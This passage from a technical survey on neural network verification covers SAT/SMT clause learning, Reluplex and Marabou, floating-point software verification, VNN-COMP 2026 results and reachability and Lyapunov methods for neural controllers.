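Suppose the solver's third guess made v5 false, and its sixth makes v1 true. The clauses then force v2, v3 and v4 to be true, which violates the last clause. The solver traces the steps backwards, finds that the values of v1 and v5 alone caused the conflict, and adds the clause "v1 is false, or v5 is true". It then returns to its third guess and discards the later ones, including the fourth and fifth, which had nothing to do with the conflict. Since v5 is still false, the new clause immediately makes v1 false.

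A learned clause with c conditions rules out one in 2^c of all possible assignments, so short clauses are the most useful.

### Adding arithmetic

DPLL(T) extends this search to SMT by adding a theory solver (the "T") to DPLL, the basic SAT procedure that Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland developed in the early 1960s. For a ReLU network, each unstable neuron gets a true/false variable that records whether it is active or inactive. The SAT solver assigns states to some of these neurons, and the theory solver checks whether any allowed input could produce those states and violate the property. If none could, the SAT solver adds a clause that excludes the combination.

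The table shows a search for a counterexample with y > 2.5 in the two-neuron network. Here the theory solver uses linear bounds.

| Neuron states | Upper bound on y | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| none fixed | 3 | guess that neuron 1 is inactive |
| 1 inactive | 2 | impossible, so learn "neuron 1 is active" |
| 1 active | 3 | guess that neuron 2 is inactive |
| 1 active, 2 inactive | 2 | impossible, so learn "neuron 2 is active" |
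| both active | 2 | impossible with no guess left to undo, so unsat |

Branch and bound ruled out the same three cases, so learning saves no work here. It helps when the solver splits on an irrelevant neuron. Suppose the network had a third input x3, also between −1 and 1, and a third neuron that added 0.1·ReLU(x3) to y. If plain branch and bound split on this neuron first, it would have to rule out the same three cases twice, once with the neuron active and once with it inactive.

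With clause learning, three are enough. When neuron 1 is inactive, y is at most 2 + 0.1, because ReLU(x3) cannot exceed 1. This argument doesn't depend on the guess about neuron 3, so the learned clause is still just "neuron 1 is active", and it applies in both halves of the search. The clause also remains valid for later queries that only narrow the question about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this to save work between queries.

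### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex avoids many case splits by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly repairs values that are out of bounds. Reluplex also lets a neuron's output r temporarily differ from ReLU(z), and repairs the mismatch in the same way.

For example, suppose we want an input to the two-neuron network that gives y ≥ 1.5. All values start at 0. Reluplex could raise y to 1.5 by setting r1 to 1.5. This violates the first ReLU constraint, so Reluplex also raises z1 to 1.5, which requires inputs that add up to 1.5, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. Now z2 is 0.5 but r2 is still 0, so Reluplex raises r2 to 0.5, and y becomes 2. All the constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found a valid input without splitting on either neuron.

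Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens bounds during the search. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the states of all the others.

They tested on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which compress a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes into less than 3 megabytes. They first compared solvers on eight simple queries that had solutions, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three, all without case splits, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

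The safety properties took longer. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, taking an average of 11 minutes per network. Another property, checked on a single network, took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits, and a third timed out. Local robustness checks took between one second and four hours. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so the running time depended heavily on the property and the input region.

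Reluplex also found an input on which one network broke a rule by giving a different output from the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, added a search based on the sum of infeasibilities. It starts from the linear relaxation, in which r can exceed ReLU(z), and adds up the excess over all neurons. A solution with a total excess of zero is a real counterexample. To keep each step a linear program, the search fixes a state for every neuron, minimises the excess, and then changes some of the states, partly at random. For the two-neuron network with y ≥ 2.5, the total can't fall below 0.5, because the real y is at most 2. A random search can't prove this by itself, so Marabou still has to split cases.

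*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) reports that its sum-of-infeasibilities method solved 730 of 990 problems, while the Reluplex procedure solved 263. On three of the eleven benchmark sets, Reluplex solved none of the problems, while the new method solved between 42 and 87 of the 90 in each.

Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT, which makes full use of clause learning, unlike Reluplex and Marabou. Its theory solver first runs a linear program and then computes linear bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. If the bounds show that an undecided neuron can only be active, or only inactive, the SAT solver fixes that state without guessing. NeuralSAT also occasionally restarts the search with a different order of neurons, but keeps the clauses it has learned.

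### How much clause learning helps

On 60 hard image-classification problems, adding restarts increased the number NeuralSAT solved from 38 to 58, or by 53%. Both versions learned clauses, so this gain measures the benefit of restarts, not of clause learning. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems without clause learning.

Duong and colleagues also point out that on their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause had 16 conditions and could exclude 2^62,448 combinations of neuron states. That is only one in 65,536 of all possible combinations.

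*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it adds a modern SAT solver, CaDiCaL, to Marabou. When Marabou rules out a case, it can list the constraints that together cause the contradiction. PICID puts only the guesses on that list into the clause, so it would leave out the irrelevant neuron 3 in the example above. The table shows the results for 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each. The comparison is fair because PICID and this version of Marabou both write proof certificates in the same format.

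| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Average time for proofs that every tool completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 40 | 82 | 522 s |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 226 s |
| PICID on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 128 s |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 49 s |

Across four benchmark sets, PICID without parallel processing completed proofs 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou. Its results on violated properties were mixed, and on one set of digit classifiers it found 25 violations while Marabou found 36. Clause learning mainly helps with proofs because a proof has to cover the whole search space, while a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one.

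NeuralSAT was faster still. Isac and colleagues attribute this to bounding methods that PICID doesn't use because they are hard to document in a proof. NeuralSAT can also split the input ranges on small problems like these. For a user who only wants speed, good bounds seem to matter more than clause learning.

### What still separates the families

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan et al., 2019) showed that earlier verification methods were special cases of branch and bound. The tools have since become even more alike, and all now share the same loop of bounding and splitting. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu et al., 2024) describes a version of Marabou that computes DeepPoly/CROWN bounds by default and can call Gurobi. PyRAT, which Kaulen and colleagues list as a tool based on abstract interpretation, also splits cases.

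Solvers still differ in how they use learned conflicts, but the difference is shrinking. For example, the BICCOS cut a1 + a3 ≥ 1 means the same as the clause "neuron 1 is active, or neuron 3 is active". A SAT solver uses the clause to fix neuron states before it computes any bounds, while BICCOS adds the cut to the bound calculation. *DeepCDCL* (2024) collects conflict clauses in a pool that several solver threads share. PICID does not yet share conflict clauses between its parallel searches.

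The families also differ in what they can express. General SMT solvers accept any combination of "and", "or" and "not", and can mix arithmetic with other theories, such as arrays and strings. A dedicated network verifier may lack this flexibility even if it uses SMT techniques. PICID, for example, doesn't yet accept an "or" between output conditions, so Isac and colleagues had to split each digit-recognition query into nine.

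The third difference is exact arithmetic. General SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, which prevents rounding errors in the solver. Katz and colleagues gave this up in Reluplex because it is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex instead measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. Exact arithmetic remains impractical for problems the size of the ACAS Xu queries. In preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues, the SMT solver CVC5 solved none of them within two hours.

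### Verifying the program that runs the network

Exact arithmetic in the solver doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program. In real arithmetic, for example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. With 32-bit numbers, however, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to 15.00000286.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general software verifiers can check the program itself. Tools such as CBMC and ESBMC translate a C program into a formula that describes every bit, then pass the formula to a SAT or SMT solver. The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs with known answers. Each of the eight verifiers tested had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

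The table shows the average share of correct answers across all eight tools and the number of correct answers from the two most successful. Wrong answers are in brackets.

| Type of program | Programs | Average correct | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 23 (33) | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 22 (33) | 25 |
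| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 55 | 16 |
| Networks that encode SAT formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The reinforcement-learning and probability-density networks come from VNN-COMP and have 64 to 512 neurons, a size that Manino and colleagues describe as the upper limit for these tools. By contrast, verifiers that work over the real numbers have proved some properties of networks with more than a million neurons.

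The averages include several tools that solved no whole networks. CBMC did much better than average, correctly solving 36% of the whole-network programs. However, all 121 of its wrong answers across the benchmark reported a violation that didn't exist, so a user would need to run each counterexample to confirm it. ESBMC made no mistakes, but it solved only 5% of the whole-network programs. On the Lipschitz-bounded networks, it completed proofs only where the hidden layers were four neurons wide, and on wider networks it found only violations. The practical limit for proofs is therefore much lower than 64 neurons in some cases.

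ESBMC hasn't steadily improved with newer versions. The 2024 version, used in the table, solved 162 programs correctly. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong.

### Why exact rounding is expensive

Rounding breaks the rules of algebra that make network verification manageable. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first would give 1. A solver therefore can't rearrange sums or cancel terms the way linear bounding methods do. Fixing the state of every ReLU doesn't leave a linear program either, because each addition and multiplication includes a rounding step.

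The formula also becomes very large. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers takes up to 576 single-bit products, before any addition or rounding. A layer connecting 64 neurons to 64 others has 4,096 multiplications, or up to 2.4 million of these products. Known weights simplify some of them, but the solver still has to handle individual bits instead of one inequality per neuron.

The order of operations matters too, and the usual file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't specify it. The rounding of functions such as the exponential also depends on the mathematical library. Manino and colleagues included the code of one such library, MUSL, which removed almost all of CBMC's wrong answers on the affected programs. But this also gave the verifiers more code to analyse, and ESBMC solved fewer programs.

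For many networks, the real-number model may be close enough to find violations. Manino and colleagues converted 208 violated VNN-COMP properties into C programs and reproduced the violation in all but two. This doesn't show that proofs carry over equally well, because a proof has to hold for every input. A sensible compromise is to verify the whole network over the real numbers with a safety margin, and use a software verifier on individual layers and activation functions.

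### Properties that suit SMT

SMT is most useful when the property has a complicated logical structure. One ACAS Xu rule allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", so a counterexample needs one of the other three advisories to score better than both. These three cases are easy to check separately. But a specification with ten independent choices between two conditions has 1,024 combinations, and a SAT solver can often rule out many of them with one learned clause. A MILP solver can represent the same choices with extra binary variables, but someone has to write that encoding.

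An SMT formula can also include several networks, or several copies of one network, and relate their inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues note that VNN-LIB 2.0 now allows this too. These queries can be hard to solve because every copy adds its own neurons. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness with two copies only for small networks. SMT is more likely to remain useful where a network is part of a larger program, because the proof may then have to combine arithmetic with reasoning about the program's data. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* predicts that such combinations will become necessary.

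Quantised networks suit bit-level solvers better than floating-point networks do. If weights and activations are 8-bit whole numbers, each multiplication needs at most 64 single-bit products instead of 576. The order of additions also doesn't matter if the running total never overflows. The solver still has to model the network's rounding and clamping.

Binarised networks are simpler still, because each neuron counts how many inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. Clauses can express this exactly, so a SAT solver can verify such a network without a theory solver, and no rounding errors make the model differ from the program. Isac and colleagues cite one such verifier that also produces proofs and checks them reliably.

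## Comparing network verifiers on common benchmarks

Most of the experiments described so far compare a few tools on problems that the developers of one tool chose. VNN-COMP is a broader comparison, because its organisers run every entrant themselves on the same problems. Ladner and colleagues report that 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026.

### How the competition works

An instance is one network, one property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier tested on 100 images. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16, a large image classifier. The average time limit across the track was about 2.4 minutes.

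Each team picked one of three rented cloud machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two each have fewer virtual processors and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a GPU machine.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and any tool with a negative total gets 0. With 24 benchmarks, the maximum score is 2,400.

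Every benchmark counts equally toward the score, however many instances it has. One instance is worth about 8 points in the smallest benchmark, which has 12 instances, and less than a tenth of a point in the largest, which has 1,080. Bright solved 57 more instances than NNV but finished two places below it. The score is useful for comparing tools across many kinds of problem, but results on the most similar benchmark are a better guide for someone with only one kind.

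A tool earns no extra credit for finishing before the time limit. The organisers adjust the limits for each tool's start-up time, which was 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. A user who restarted the tool for each of 10,000 small queries would spend more than 15 hours on start-up alone.

| Tool | Main technology | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU, with cuts | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
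| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, and branch and bound on a GPU | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with case splitting | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with linear bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with case splitting on a GPU | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
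| SuperSimple | An attack, then linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | Star sets and zonotopes on CPUs | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients. If that fails, it computes CROWN bounds and then α-CROWN bounds, and it returns "unknown" if these are too loose. It ran without a GPU and still solved 46% of the instances.

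It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Much of its success with violations came from the sentence classifiers, and without them the figures are 66% and 24%. A user who mainly wants to find errors can therefore do fairly well with an attack that takes an afternoon to set up, while the more elaborate tools are worth the extra effort mainly for proofs.

### How far to trust the ranking

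The results strongly support bound propagation combined with branch and bound on a GPU as the best general approach to these problems. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck solved 92%, while no other tool reached 80%.

α,β-CROWN's developers proposed 7 of the 24 benchmarks, which might have given their tool an advantage. But it got the full 100 points on each of the 17 benchmarks that other people proposed, and lost points only on three from its own team.

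The ranking is much weaker evidence about the four solver families. No general SMT solver, BDD tool or pure MILP solver took part, and neither did Marabou. NeuralSAT represents clause learning, but it computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. Its rank also depended on the penalties. If wrong answers had scored zero, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

Developers can also tune their tools' settings for each benchmark. An ordinary user is unlikely to find equally good settings for a new network. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, which may matter more to such a user than a few places in the ranking. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

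*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), a Leiden University study by König, Bosman and colleagues, compares several CPU and GPU verifiers on local robustness properties of 79 networks. No tool was best on every problem, and different tools often solved different instances, so running several could solve more. In VNN-COMP 2026, only two tools solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on any regular benchmark. Vibecheck solved one more on TinyImageNet, and ACT reported more proofs for vision transformers. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Leiden study used older tools and the competition tools were tuned. For a network unlike those in the competition, a second tool is still worth trying.

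The choice of benchmarks also affects the rankings. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, which favours problems that many tools can already handle. The rest go into an extended track, where only six tools are ranked. One benchmark there, a new variant of ACAS Xu, has 50 instances in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38, although Vibecheck ranked above PyRAT in the regular track.

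Most properties in the regular track are local, so success on them is weak evidence that a verifier will succeed on properties that must hold over the whole input space.

The proposers also filter their instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify, because these were too easy. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the remaining instances, but its success rate on randomly chosen images would be higher. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images that simple bounds could verify and those on which a strong attack succeeded. The percentages are useful for comparing tools, but they don't measure what share of ordinary queries a tool will solve.

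Finally, some results counted as proofs are not proofs. SobolBox samples a network at many points, searches near the extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 115 proofs on ACAS Xu under this rule.

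ACT's result on the vision transformers needs similar caution. ACT finished tenth overall, but it reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This claim alone cut α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most instances with counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's transformer result may be correct, but it needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

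### Large networks and hard problems

Papers on verification often advertise the size of the largest network they handled. The competition shows why this number can mislead.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Number of inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
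| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all of its properties. Some of these properties let only one pixel change, which leaves few neurons unstable, but that doesn't explain the whole result because others let every pixel change. The time limit also averaged 20 minutes for VGG-16, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers.

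The lattice networks are nominally large, but most of their weights are zero because their designer combined several parallel computations into one fully connected network. They also have only two inputs, so splitting the input ranges works well. Five tools solved all 32 instances.

On a network with only 275 parameters from a control problem, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 properties that hold, and no other tool proved any.

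The ReluSplitter benchmark shows that a network can become harder to verify even when the function it computes stays the same. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrite an existing network so that some stable neurons become unstable. The property is true of the new network if and only if it is true of the original. The benchmark has 120 instances, including some of the original networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

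To judge a claim that a verifier "scales to 100 million parameters", readers also need to know how many inputs could change, by how much, and how many neurons were unstable. Without this information, the parameter count mostly shows that the network fits in memory.

### Networks trained for verification still time out

Certified training makes bounds tighter, but complete verification can still be slow. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with the mixture of adversarial and interval loss described earlier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and these alone used more than 800 hours of computing time.

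Most of them came from two networks for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy is nearly 6 points lower. Any image that timed out could still be robust, so the true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the ordinary network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust. It may be sensible to choose the ordinary network because it is easier to verify, but that is a different criterion from robustness.

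At the larger radius of 8/255, only about 1.3% of queries timed out for either width, but the verifier certified only about 35% of images. A low timeout rate means that the verifier usually reached an answer, even if the network isn't robust.

Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark of 60 instances. For each network, he took two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three that had timed out. This selection works against α,β-CROWN, which had already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances. It still came first with 38 solved, ahead of Vibecheck with 33, NeuralSAT with 20 and PyRAT with 16. SuperSimple found all 11 violations that any tool found, but did not prove any properties.

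### How fast the tools are improving

The clearest long-term comparison uses ACAS Xu. In 2017, Reluplex needed 50 hours for one of the ACAS Xu properties. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries in the standard set within the limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT finished each of the first 45 in less than 3 seconds. Better hardware explains part of this speedup, but going from hours to seconds on problems of the same size also requires better algorithms.

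Year-to-year progress is harder to measure. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 competition with 16 regular benchmarks and seven tools in the final ranking. A year later, there were 24 benchmarks and 13 tools. Scores from different years can't be compared, because each benchmark score is relative to that year's best tool. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track yearly progress.

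NeuralSAT's rank gives a rough measure of how much the field changed between 2025 and 2026, because the reports for both years list the same version of its code. It finished second in 2024, according to George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader in AI* (2025), and second again in 2025, but fourth in 2026. Vibecheck was new that year, and PyRAT, which had finished third, moved from a CPU machine to a GPU machine. Changes to the benchmarks and the penalties may also have contributed to NeuralSAT's drop.

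The top of the table has been much more stable, with α,β-CROWN winning every year since 2021. In 2026 it solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so those 13 can no longer measure its improvement. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved, 200 involve image classifiers, and 77 of those involve vision transformers. Further progress will probably show up there first.

### Vibecheck, a verifier written in two months

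Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques in the table above, and its developers think its GPU-based branch and bound may be new.

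The verifier finished second at its first attempt, 56 instances behind a tool that several universities have developed for years. It gave no wrong answers. nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, solved fewer than half as many instances, though it ran without a GPU.

Before Vibecheck, Bak had spent years building verifiers, and he helps to organise the competition. He knew which methods to combine and how to test the result. The published benchmarks also gave the AI model thousands of examples on which to measure each change. A project without these advantages might go much less smoothly, so Vibecheck doesn't show that anyone can now produce a competitive verifier.

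Vibecheck did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any of the 24 benchmarks. This suggests that AI models have made it easy to reimplement and combine known methods, but have not made the hard instances easier to solve. If queries time out in α,β-CROWN, a new implementation of the same ideas probably won't solve many of them.

Now that verifiers take less work to build and extend, a tool's lead may not last long, so it makes sense to keep networks in ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB, which makes switching easy. Missing features also matter less than they used to, because adding support for an unusual layer may take days instead of months. But there will be more verifiers with little history of use, and a competition can expose only the bugs that its benchmarks trigger. Proof certificates are therefore more valuable for a new tool than for one that many people have used for years.

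AI models may eventually help with this problem too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Proving that a neural network verifier is sound would be a different and probably harder task, but the effort required may fall in the same way.

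### Running a comparison on your own problem

Competition results can narrow the choice to a few tools, but a test on the actual network is still necessary. A small test takes only a few days.

1. Write the properties in VNN-LIB and draw about 100 queries at random from those you will need to answer. Don't remove the easy ones, because you want to know the real success rate. Add a few queries whose answers you already know, including some violated properties with counterexamples that are hard to find.

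2. Run a simple baseline such as SuperSimple first. If it solves nearly everything, you may not need a more complicated tool. For the queries it leaves open, count the unstable neurons.

3. Try two or three tools that work differently on the open queries. α,β-CROWN is the natural first choice. NeuralSAT is a reasonable second if you don't want to tune settings, and a MILP solver with tight bounds is worth including for a small, fully connected network. Check the licences before you start, since several tools need Gurobi or MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source.

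4. Use machines of similar cost and the same time limit for every tool, and start with the default settings. If you tune a tool, do it on half of the queries and report the results on the other half.

5. Record proofs, violations, timeouts and "unknown" answers separately. Plot how many queries each tool has solved after 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds. If the curve is flat after 100 seconds, a longer limit will mostly waste money. Don't compare average times over solved queries only, because a tool that gives up on all the hard ones will look fast.

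6. Compare the tools query by query. Suppose tool A alone solves nine queries and tool B alone solves one. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. A split of six to four could easily be chance, and it would be a reason to run both tools.

7. Run every counterexample through the deployed network, and investigate every query on which two tools disagree. A tool that gives the wrong answer to one of your known queries should drop out until its developers explain why.

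8. Repeat the test with a larger input region and, if possible, with the next version of your network. The number of queries a tool solves can fall sharply when the region grows, and it is better to discover this before committing to a radius.

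## Verifying neural networks that control physical systems

A network that controls a physical system repeatedly reads the system's state and picks an action, which affects the state it reads next. A proof about this loop is harder than a proof about one pass through the network, because any looseness in the bounds for one step carries over into the input bounds for the next.

Suppose each step adds the control u to the state x, and the controller computes u = −0.5x. The state halves at every step, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. Interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the ranges of x and u as if the two were unrelated, which gives −1.5 to 1.5, three times too wide. After ten steps, the true range is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed range is about −58 to 58.

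Verifiers deal with this in two ways. They can enclose the reachable states in tighter shapes over a limited time, or they can look for a function of the state whose properties imply safety or stability, which avoids tracing the loop step by step.

### Enclosing every state over a time horizon

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set containing every state the system can reach up to a chosen time. At each control step, a method such as CROWN or zonotope propagation bounds the network's output, and a second method bounds how the physical system moves until the controller acts again. Many tools use Taylor models for the second method. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the error, so it preserves the relationship between the state x and the control input u that plain intervals lose.

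ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, includes a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 benchmarks, which contain 23 problems. The systems have up to 12 state variables. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, settled 21 of the 23 problems. CORA settled 20, plus an easier version of another, and JuliaReach settled 15. The fourth tool, immrax, reported results for six, using a different model of the loop. The table shows how long the other three took to prove some of the properties.

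| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
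| Cart-pole | 4 | 227 s (smaller initial set) | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The number of state variables predicts these times poorly. The cart-pole has four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 rounds, compared with 50 rounds in the quadrotor problem. CORA proved the cart-pole property only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each direction, or about 2.6% of its volume. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's enclosure grew explosively although simulations looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the target.

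Whether a tool can prove a property depends heavily on the size of the initial set. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor property for the whole initial set by dividing it into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for a set one hundredth as wide in each of six directions, which has a trillionth of the volume.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640.

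All the tools ran on the same server, whose published specification lists no graphics processor. That may have slowed CROWN-Reach, which can use one. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools solved essentially the same problems as before. The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

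A reachability proof covers only its time horizon, which for the quadrotor result is the first five seconds of flight. However, if the final enclosure fits inside the initial set, the same proof applies again from there, so the guarantee holds indefinitely.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A control certificate can cover an unlimited time with a condition on a single step. To prove stability, the designer looks for a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like stored energy. If f gives the next state and the equilibrium is at 0, the conditions are

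V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region other than 0.

In the example, f(x) = 0.5x. If V(x) = x², then V(f(x)) = 0.25x², so V falls by 0.75x² at every step, which is positive unless x is 0. To check this, we ask a solver whether the region contains a nonzero x with V(f(x)) ≥ V(x).

Bound propagation can check whether V decreases by splitting the region into pieces. On a piece from a to b, with a positive, the largest next value of V is 0.25b² and the smallest current value is a². The bounds therefore prove that V decreases on the piece whenever b is less than 2a. Seven pieces cover the range from 0.01 to 1, and seven more cover the range from −1 to −0.01. But no piece that touches 0 can pass, however small, because the smallest current value of V on it is 0.

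Most verifiers therefore leave out a small area around the equilibrium or allow a tiny violation. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the area is left out, the system still reaches it in finite time and then stays close to it, under some further conditions.

The state must also remain in the region where the proof applies. The usual solution is to certify only the states with V(x) below some limit ρ. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) combines the requirements into one query over a box. A counterexample is a state in the box with V(x) < ρ where either V doesn't fall fast enough or the next state is outside the box. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, even at states the certificate didn't need to cover. Under that stricter condition, Yang and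 colleagues could always find violations for their quadrotor.

For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B, which separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *BarrierBench* (2025), which tests language models on finding such functions, requires B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set and B(x) > 0 on the unsafe set. A third condition must ensure that the system never moves from the initial set to the unsafe set. For a discrete-time system, where f(x) is the state that follows x, it is enough that B(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

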